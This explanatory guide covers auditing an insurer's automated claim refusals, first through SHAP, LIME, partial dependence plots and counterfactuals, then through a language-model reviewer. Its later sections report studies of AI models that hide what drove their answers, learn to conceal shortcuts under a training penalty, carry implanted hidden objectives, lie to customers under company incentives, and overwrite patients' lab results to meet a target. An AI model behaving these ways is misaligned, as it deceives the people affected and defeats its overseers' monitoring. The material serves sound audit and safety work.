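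Suppose the insurer's model uses only need and price to give each request a probability of approval, and refuses any request below 0.50. One stroke patient has greater need than most, but her stay is expensive, and the model gives her 0.40. SHAP compares this with the average for a reference group, called the baseline. Here the baseline is a sample of other stroke patients. To treat a feature as unknown, the software replaces it with values from the reference group, runs the model on each version and averages the outputs. Suppose the average is 0.60 with neither feature known, 0.80 with only her need known, and 0.30 with only her price known.

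With *n* features, the share of feature *j* is

share of *j* = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of features that does not include *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only those features are known. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. In effect, the software reveals the features one at a time, measures how much revealing *j* changes the output, and averages that change over every possible order, of which there are only two when there are two features.

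| Order | Effect of need | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|
| Need, then price | 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20 | 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 |
| Price, then need | 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| **Average** | **+0.15** | **−0.35** |

The shares add up to −0.20, the difference between the patient's 0.40 and the group's 0.60. Her price counted against her more than her need counted in her favour.

Now suppose the insurer compares her only with patients whose stays cost the same as hers but whose needs vary as much as everyone else's. The average for this group is 0.30. Price gets a share of zero because everyone in the group has the same price, and need gets +0.10. Price has disappeared from the chart, although the model and the refusal are the same as before. If the insurer instead compares her with patients who have the same need, the average is 0.80, need gets zero and price gets −0.40.

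All three charts are correct, but they show different comparisons. An auditor checking whether the insurer ignores price should use patients with equal need as the baseline and distrust any chart without a stated baseline.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that when features tend to rise and fall together, two standard ways of filling in unknown features can give contradictory explanations. Suppose the model uses price but not length of stay. The interventional method fills in price without regard to length, so length gets zero and price gets the whole effect, say −0.30. The conditional method uses only reference patients who resemble this one in the features already known. Since long stays are usually expensive, revealing her long stay alone might lower the average from 0.60 to 0.40. Length would then get −0.10 and price −0.20, although the model ignores length.

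The paper recommends the interventional method as the default for models built from decision trees. The method suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs the software uses. But it would give price no share if the developers had removed price from the inputs and the model was using the hospital's name as a proxy for price.

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires covering every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. For tree models, a version called TreeSHAP calculates the exact values quickly. For other models, KernelSHAP estimates them from a random sample of the sets, so its results can change from one run to the next.

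### Formulas, curves and small changes

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one request. The software alters the request thousands of times, runs the copies through the model and fits a simple formula to the outputs. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) set out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the formula with the smallest value of

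Σ closeness × (model's output − formula's output)² + penalty for complexity

The sum covers all the copies, with the most weight on those most like the original. The result might be that, for requests like hers, each extra $1,000 lowers the probability of approval by 2 percentage points. LIME therefore gives a slope, while SHAP gives a share of a difference. For a patient whose stay costs exactly the average, SHAP could correctly give price a share near zero while LIME correctly gives it a steep slope.

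A partial dependence plot describes the model's average behaviour. To draw one for price, the software gives every patient the same price *v*, leaves their other features alone and averages the outputs:

average output at price *v* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *f*(*v*, other features of patient *i*)

Here *f* is the model and *n* is the number of patients. The software repeats this calculation for each price on the chart. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) points out that a flat line can mean either that a feature has no effect or that its effects on different people cancel out. If a higher price lowered approval by 20 points for stroke patients and raised it by 20 points for an equal number of hip patients, the line would be flat. Drawing a separate line for each patient would reveal these opposing effects.

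Counterfactual explanations are meant for people who want to do something about a decision. The example in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, the software searches for the changed case *x*′ that minimises

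λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original case, *y*′ is the output the person wanted, and *d* is the distance between the two cases. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then add the results.

The log entry for the insurer's stroke patient included a change of this kind, from 24 days to 14, which the system would have accepted. If requests typically vary by 5 days, the distance is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. Suppose cutting the daily rate by $450 would also have worked, and rates typically vary by $150. That distance is 450 ÷ 150 = 3, so a tool that reports only the closest change would show the shorter stay and omit the lower rate.

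Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals, and warn that a feature may have affected the decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. The counterfactuals for Black students showed that they would have received better predictions if they had been white. Those for white students did not mention race, although the same network had scored them. A poor measure of distance also produced nonsensical counterfactuals, including one that required a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum.

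A counterfactual can be accurate and still fail to justify the decision. The insurer could truthfully tell the patient that it would have approved 14 days, but this would not show that she could recover in that time.

### When the tools disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen tools disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another.

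The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, each method ranked the seven features by importance for each person. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were roughly opposite for some defendants. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered.

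Those models are now old, but some of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves, because some measure a slope and others a share. More worryingly, when explanations conflicted, practitioners in 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

An organisation under investigation has a stronger reason to make misleading choices. Kareem and Çeliktaş point out that it can pick, after the fact, the explanation tool that makes its model look least biased. It can do the same with the baseline. An auditor should therefore choose the tool, its settings and the baseline before anyone sees a chart, as the board sets the pass marks before seeing the results.

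Charts are even less reliable when the auditor has to train a substitute because the original model is unavailable. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an investigation by The Markup into Amazon's product recommendations. The paper builds several stand-ins for Amazon's system and finds that SHAP gives contradictory explanations for two of them, even though both are the same type of model with different settings.

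### What an attribution does not predict

Even when the software has calculated a negative share for price perfectly, a lower price may not help, though people often assume it would. Suppose the patient's stay costs $30,000. One model might approve almost everyone below $20,000 and treat all stays between $25,000 and $35,000 alike. Another might lower the probability of approval a little with every extra dollar. Both could give her price a share of −0.35, because the share depends partly on how the model treats the cheaper stays in the reference group. A discount of $3,000 would improve her chances only under the second model.

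Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treat features separately when the model does. SHAP is one of them. Suppose somebody uses only these shares to judge whether changing a feature slightly would change the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a real effect, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding no effect. For any reasonably flexible type of model, the guaranteed values satisfy

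sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the shares are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof works because a model's behaviour can be kept fixed near one patient and changed elsewhere to give her shares any chosen value.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They compared the attributions for 20 cases per network with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed on others. The networks were small by today's standards, but the proof also applies to larger ones.

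An auditor can check whether a model reacts to a feature by running it many times with that feature changed, which is also how a counterfactual test works. In one calculated example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the models that react to a small change, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the output changes gradually, but a tree model's output can jump.

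*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated. It also shows that giving a group of features one attribution can avoid the problem. The insurer's auditor could therefore ask for a single attribution for the daily rate, the hospital's name and its postcode together.

### The newest tests

Recent evidence is more favourable to SHAP when the task is to summarise a model's behaviour across many cases. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, adding up the effects it assigns to them should reproduce the model's predictions. They tested SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and a related type of curve on 13 real datasets, 9 artificial ones and four types of model. SHAP did best on real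 data, where features tend to be related. Partial dependence plots did slightly better than SHAP when the features were independent, as expected from the mathematics.

This is compatible with the impossibility result. SHAP can give a good picture of how price affects the insurer's model overall and still be a poor guide to whether a discount would help one patient.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how much an explanation depends on how the data is recorded. He or she trained a model to predict income from US census records, then replaced exact ages with three, five or ten age bands without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people tested. But between 45 and 94 per cent of them, depending on the bands, had a large change in the SHAP share for age with no change in the predicted class. A change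 counted as large if it was bigger than 95 per cent of the changes caused by running SHAP again, so some of these changes may not matter in practice. The features' order of importance hardly changed.

An auditor can therefore rely more on the ranking of price above age in importance than on the figure of −0.35. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs. By contrast, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ranked KernelSHAP as less robust than LIME. Robustness usually refers to how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly, so the two findings may not conflict.

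Software vendors may quote a quality score for their explanations, but the score may mean little. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations, some widely used measures rated the damaged versions above the originals.

### Models built to look innocent

A dishonest developer can build a model to mislead these tools. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues exploited this by altering models that made decisions using only race or sex. The altered models still discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones. In the criminal justice data, LIME never ranked race as the most important feature, and SHAP did so for only a minority of defendants.

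Xin and colleagues did something similar with partial dependence plots. They used nearly 100,000 French car insurance records to train a model that predicted claims. A plot for the driver's age is made by setting every customer's age to the same value, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other ages. This creates impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 30 years. The researchers changed the model's behaviour mainly for such cases, which made the age plot almost flat while keeping most of the predictions for real customers. This matters because, under guidance for US insurance regulators, insurers are expected to submit plots of this kind for some types of model.

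Both teams built the misleading models themselves, so their results show that the deception is possible but not that any company has tried it. Xin and colleagues found that drawing every individual's curve helped expose the manipulation, whereas adding only the 10th and 90th percentile curves revealed much less. They assumed that the regulator could not inspect the code. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested automatic checks on models like those of Slack and colleagues. One check, AXE, always gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones.

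An auditor with a reliable decision log can use a simpler defence and compare how the model treated real people. If the model refuses expensive patients, that pattern will appear in its refusals even if its plots show no sign of it. Huang and Hooker give company leaders similar advice in a 2026 article for the Wharton business school, based on the insurance research. They recommend treating plots as "signals, not proof" and examining the model's outputs for real groups of customers. They argue that when a board approves a model because its plots look good, it has not necessarily approved the decisions the model will make.

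### Using a model people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. One of her reasons is that an explanation produced afterwards can never match the model completely. If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, the organisation could use it to make the decisions and discard the model.

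A points system is one kind of interpretable model. The insurer could give a patient points for needing two types of therapy, for being able to take part every day and for needing regular medical supervision, and approve anyone above a set total. A generalised additive model is more flexible. It fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values, so anyone can see how much each feature contributed. Researchers caught the asthma error in the pneumonia predictions because they could read the model.

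The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that in a decade of credit-scoring comparisons, collections of decision trees beat logistic regression by a "material but not overwhelming" margin. But Xin and colleagues cite work in which additive models came close to the accuracy of complex ones.

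These comparisons do not establish a general rate, so the insurer should compare both kinds of model on cases that its doctors have reviewed. Suppose the complex model wrongly refuses 4.0 per cent of qualifying patients and the points system 4.4 per cent. With about 90,000 qualifying requests a year, the points system would wrongly refuse 360 more people. That is a serious harm, though patients who can see which points they missed may get more of the mistakes corrected.

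There is less reason to expect the insurer's existing model to be more accurate, because its developers trained it to predict cost. A simple system based on the coverage criteria could easily make fewer wrongful refusals.

The insurer would still need blind re-review if it used a readable model. Such a model can break the insurer's promise, for example by deducting points for a high daily rate. Krishna and colleagues also cite research in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to notice and correct mistakes.

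### What an executive can say

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". If price has a large share of the attribution, auditors have reason to suspect that it affects decisions, but they need a counterfactual test to confirm this.

The table applies this to an executive whose only evidence is the stroke patient's original chart, which shows need at +0.15 and price at −0.35.

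| The executive can say | The executive cannot say |
|---|---|
| "Compared with other stroke patients, this tool attributes a 35-point drop in her probability of approval to price." | "She would have been approved if her stay had cost $3,000 less." |
| "We have a reason to test whether price affects our decisions." | "Price causes most of our refusals." |
| "The tool found that her need counted in her favour." | "We gave her need the weight that our criteria require." |
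| "The chart describes the software's output." | "The chart explains why the nurse confirmed the refusal." |

An executive cannot conclude that the model ignores price just because a chart gives price a share of zero, since a different baseline might give it −0.40. If the chart shows no effect but the counterfactual test shows that raising the price increases refusals, the auditor should rely on the test.

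If the chart gives price a large share but the test changes hardly any decisions, the auditor should also change the other clues to price, such as the hospital's name, before clearing the insurer. Whatever the result, the executive cannot tell the patient that the refusal was correct until a doctor has compared her file with the coverage criteria.

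## When the decision-maker is a language model

Suppose the insurer replaces its cost model with a language model that reviews requests. The language model reads the hospital's letter and therapy notes, compares them with the coverage criteria, recommends approval or refusal, and writes a paragraph of reasons for the patient's letter. An executive who has to explain a refusal can read out that paragraph. It will sound much better than "the score was 0.81", but it may not include what led to the decision.

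### What changes for the auditor

The developer of a general language model did not train it to predict the cost of rehabilitation or to apply this insurer's criteria, so the insurer steers it with a prompt, the written instructions that accompany every request. Adding the sentence "Consider the responsible use of plan resources when reviewing long stays" can change the model's decisions the same day, without any retraining. The auditor can read the prompt, unlike a model's millions of numerical settings, but reading the added sentence does not reveal how many refusals it causes. To find out, the auditor has to run the same requests with and without it.

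A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its decisions can vary between runs. Suppose it refuses one patient in a tenth of runs. If the auditor tests her case five times, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that every run approves her and the auditor misses the problem. With twenty runs, the chance falls to 12 per cent. The insurer promised to decide by the criteria, so a patient's therapy should not depend on which run she gets, even if the reviewer is right on average.

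The insurer probably rents the model from a vendor, which may update or withdraw it. Auditors may therefore learn little about the autumn version from an audit of the spring one.

Blind re-review works the same way for a language model, and the insurer shouldn't assume a more capable model will pass. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested language models on 3,780 motor, property and health insurance cases and found that they were not yet consistently reliable at deciding claims.

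### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and it is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The usual test is to add a hint to a question, check whether the hint changes the answer, and then look for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration that a language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one of their tests, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Some of these models used a hint in a question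 to answer it but wrote that they saw no hints.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 per cent. It suggests that the difference may come from its more explicit hints, changes to the model between the tests, and its broader definition of a mention. A single faithfulness percentage for a model is therefore of little use. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that the position and delivery of the cue also matter, so the insurer's auditor should test the cost instruction where it appears in the prompt.

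Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. That seems fair in general, since no short text can list every influence on an answer, but it doesn't much help the insurer, which promised that price would have no influence at all.

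Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study to the insurer's situation, *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven language models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and used matched pairs to find features that changed the decisions. They reported a feature as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs that got different decisions.

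In one loan test, researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it judged the applicant's debts too high in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points. If the insurer's reviewer did the same, it would favour patients whose hospitals write more formal letters.

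To check the method, the researchers planted biases in one model through its prompt. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases that the prompt told the model to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated openly. But it can only find features that a person or another model has proposed testing. Most of the hidden effects were between 2 and 6 points, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study also found that a reasoning model and a related model without reasoning training disclosed about equally often, which seems at odds with the more optimistic result above.

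Arcuschin and colleagues count a feature as mentioned even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor". Under that rule, a letter stating that price played no part in the decision would count as disclosing price. If the price test shows that it did play a part, the statement is false, and an auditor should count it separately rather than as a disclosure.

It may be harder to check newer models by reading their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

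Davies and Bearman propose five things that developers should disclose, including faithfulness scores and outside access to the raw reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each disclosed only some of them. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold raw reasoning, because competitors could train models on it. The insurer may therefore have only the finished paragraph, and its auditor should ask the vendor exactly what the "reasoning" field in the log contains.

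### How a penalty can hide the problem

An organisation can make a model's written reasoning less informative by penalising it during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means scoring well without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

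The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. If the shortcuts themselves increased that much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80, proportionally much less than the words did.

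In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. It shows that the effect can happen but not how large it would be elsewhere.

The insurer could produce the same effect without meaning to. Suppose its lawyers reject every draft letter that mentions price, and the vendor trains the reviewer on the accepted drafts. Price would disappear from the letters but might still affect the decisions. The auditor should ask whether anyone has trained or instructed the reviewer on what it may mention in its reasons.

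### Looking for undisclosed objectives

The insurer's auditor already suspects that cost influences the decisions and can test for it, but an objective nobody suspects is harder to find. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's internal settings and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

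Such exercises need fresh teams every time, because people who know the answer can't take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess to it in two ways, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

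| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 per cent |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0 per cent |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2 per cent |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6 per cent |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 per cent |
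| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 per cent |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3 per cent |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. This can reveal things the model has learned not to state as an assistant. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers in 29 out of 32 runs on two of the models, because it kept inventing users who worked there. Tools that examine the model's internal workings helped on some of the easier models but never matched the best of the other tools.

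Several tools produced good evidence by themselves but helped the agent little. Sometimes the agent did not use them, and it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Models adjusted for honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these. It also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries described one model as growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the implanted behaviour, but the agent attributed this to flattery.

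The training method mattered as much as the tools. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and nine of the twelve additional tools made the investigator perform worse than it did with chat alone. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

These models are only a rough guide to the insurer's reviewer. The researchers implanted each behaviour deliberately and trained the models to deny it, which an ordinary business has little reason to do. An insurer's preference for saving money is more likely to appear in the prompt, the managers' bonuses or the vendor's contract, where an auditor can read it. The auditor also doesn't need ten guesses, because they start with a specific suspicion.

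In other ways the insurer's auditor has a harder job. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. If the vendor had trained the reviewer on ten years of the insurer's past decisions, it might have picked up a slight bias against approving long stays. Nobody would have documented the bias, and questioning the reviewer might not reveal it, however long the auditor tried. Comparing its decisions on a thousand matched pairs of cases would be a better way to look for it.

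### Agents with targets to meet

Researchers have also tested what models do when following the rules costs their operator money. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents in eight fields, including health insurance claims. In 64 of the 112 cases, the written policy entitled the customer to what they asked for. Each model first answered a neutral question about the entitlement, then dealt with a simulated customer under a private instruction that favoured the company's preferred outcome but never told it to lie. The researchers scored only the cases in which the model had answered the neutral question correctly, so that they would not mistake ignorance for lying.

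On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. When the instructions told the models to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation, the average rose to about 69 per cent. Invented policies were the most common kind of falsehood in five of the eight fields. An auditor can check for these fairly easily by comparing every rule the letters cite with the insurer's actual criteria.

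The false claims worked more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that made them most often, the success rate without explicit instructions to deceive was about 18 per cent with distrustful customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones. The customers were software, so real patients may behave differently. But the result is another reason not to rely on complaints, since patients who believe a false reason won't make any.

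Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models office tasks with performance targets that the models could reach only by breaking a rule. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One model labelled these 25 results data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them all.

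Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs. Each scenario had one version that demanded the result and another that only described the target as desirable. The softer wording often made little difference, and in 30 cases a model broke the rules only under that wording. Mild wording about savings is therefore not enough for an auditor to clear the insurer's prompt.

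When later asked to judge their own conduct, most of the models identified most of their violations as unethical. A reviewer that can state the coverage criteria perfectly may still depart from them when it has a target to meet.

These rates do not predict how often a real reviewer would misbehave. Both sets of scenarios were artificial and designed to elicit misbehaviour, and other language models did the scoring. Results for the same model also differed widely. GPT-5.5 made no false claims to customers in one study, even when instructed to, but broke the rules in 21.2 per cent of the office tasks in the other. A vendor's good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the insurer's system, which has its own prompt, tools and targets.

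The newest models may behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) reports on research that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The insurer would still have to check which model it is renting.

### A procedure for the insurer's reviewer

The auditor begins by freezing the model version. The contract should name an exact version, because a vendor can change the model behind a product name. It should also require the vendor to give notice before any change and to keep the old version available for some weeks afterwards.

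The decision log should include the full prompt, the model's settings, the version of the criteria it retrieved, and the records of any tools it used. Staff should need approval to edit the prompt, as they would to change a cut-off. The auditor also reads earlier versions of the prompt, since a deleted sentence about savings may explain last spring's refusals.

The auditor runs the language model on the same request many times, instead of replaying the decision exactly as with the old model. If the log contains a refusal but 20 new runs all approve the patient, the log probably records the wrong version or prompt. A model that refused her a fifth of the time would approve her 20 times in a row only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). The auditor also reports how many patients get different decisions in different runs, and the insurer can send those requests to a doctor.

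To compare the stated reasons with tested effects, the auditor repeats the price test with 1,000 pairs, running each version five times and taking the more frequent decision. Suppose the reviewer refuses 60 patients only at the higher price and 10 only at the lower one. The net effect is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6, so the insurer exceeds its 2-point limit and fails the test. The auditor then reads the 60 refusals. Perhaps 6 cite price, 4 state that price did not matter, and 50 state that the patient has "limited potential to benefit from therapy". In those 50 pairs, the reviewer approved the stay on the same medical evidence when it was cheaper. The executives should not send out the reviewer's written explanation as the reason for a refusal.

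The auditor can also work out how the reviewer weighs the two kinds of error. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) did this for emergency triage. In separate queries, the researchers asked models for a probability and for a decision, then calculated the ratio of costs that best explained the decisions. For the insurer, let *p* be the reviewer's own estimate of the probability that a stay qualifies. A consistent reviewer approves when

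*p* × harm of a wrongful refusal > (1 − *p*) × harm of a wrongful approval.

If the reviewer switches from refusal to approval at *p* = 0.8, it acts as if a wrongful approval were four times as harmful as a wrongful refusal (0.8 ÷ 0.2). A board that considered wrongful refusals twice as harmful would want it to switch at *p* = 1/3. The triage study also stated different ratios of harm in the prompt, and the insurer's auditor can state the board's ratio there to see whether the decisions change. The model also produces the estimates of *p*, so the auditor should check them against the doctors' judgements.

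All of this needs repeating after each update, including changes to the prompt. A newer model may follow the insurer's rules less well even if it is better at most other things. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violation rates fell in five families and rose in four. The rate rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

For a retest, the auditor runs 1,000 past requests through the old and new versions, and doctors review only the cases where the usual decision changed. Suppose the new version refuses 60 patients whom the old one approved, and approves 20 whom the old one refused. If the doctors find that 45 of the 60 qualified, and 12 of the 20, the update adds 33 wrongful refusals per 1,000 requests, or about 3,300 a year. The insurer should keep the old version until the new one is fixed. Some of the test requests should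 be new each time, because staff who know the test cases may adjust the prompt until the reviewer decides those cases correctly.

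## Reporting the findings and deciding who must act

The tests on the insurer's original cost model produced an estimate of 5,000 wrongful refusals a year and good evidence that price affects the decisions. The people who can stop this are the executives who could not explain the refusals. They can act without learning how the model works, but they need to know exactly what is wrong, how sure the auditor is, and which of them can fix it.

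### Writing a finding

The US government's auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, divide a finding into four parts: the criterion (what should happen), the condition (what does happen), the cause (why they differ), and the effect (the harm that results).

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The insurer's policy documents commit it to approving every stay that meets the coverage criteria. Before the audit, the board agreed that at most 5 per cent of refusals could be wrong. |
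| Condition | About 5,000 of the 12,000 refusals were wrong, or 42 per cent. Allowing for mistakes by the reviewing doctors could reduce this to 31 per cent. |
| Cause | The developers trained the model to predict cost. In a test on 1,000 pairs of requests, raising the hospital's daily rate from $900 to $1,500 increased the software's refusals from 10 to 19 per cent. Nurses spent an average of three minutes on each refusal, and their managers' rankings depended on savings. |
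| Effect | About 2,950 patients who qualified never appealed and never got the cover they were owed, worth about $59 million. Another 2,052 got it only after an appeal. |

The auditor should state how strong the evidence is for each part of the finding. The evidence for the condition is strong, because the insurer fails by a wide margin even on the lower estimate. The cause is less certain. The price test shows that price changes some decisions, but not how many of the 5,000 errors price caused, and nobody has tested whether the rankings made nurses hurry. The account of the effect leaves out the patients' health, because nobody has checked how many fell at home or went back to hospital.

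Auditors often give the cause as something like "weak AI governance", which gives the board nothing specific to change. Blaming the errors on the executives' inability to explain the model would also be a mistake, because the model would refuse the same patients even if the chief executive knew its full specification. The executives' lack of understanding helps explain why nobody noticed the errors, so it belongs in a separate finding.

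The estimated error rate for approvals is exactly the 5 per cent pass mark, so the auditor should report that there is not enough information to pass or fail the insurer on them, and recommend a larger sample.

Before publishing, the auditor gives the insurer a draft so that it can correct factual mistakes. If the insurer disagrees with a conclusion, the auditor can print the objection beside the finding, but should not let the insurer rewrite the finding.

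### Matching actions to results

Different results call for different remedies, and often for different people to carry them out.

| Result | Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many refusals are wrong | Stop automatic refusals and have a doctor decide every request the model would refuse | Chief executive |
| A higher price makes the software refuse more patients | Train a new model to predict whether a stay meets the criteria | Head of technology, with the vendor if there is one |
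| Price matters more in the final decisions than in the software's recommendations | Stop ranking managers on savings | Whoever sets their pay |
| Some refusals that nobody appealed are wrong | Reopen those cases | Head of claims, with money from the board |
| Errors are as common for cheap stays as for expensive ones | Look for missing or mistyped data before replacing the model | Head of operations |

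The insurer should suspend automatic refusals first, because a new model may take months to build and each month of delay means another 1,000 refusals, about 420 of them wrong. Automatic approvals can continue. If doctors spend 15 minutes on each request that the model would have refused, the reviews will take 3,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time doctors. The therapy itself will cost more, about $59 million a year that the insurer now avoids paying. Premiums may have to rise, but customers have already paid for policies that promise this therapy.

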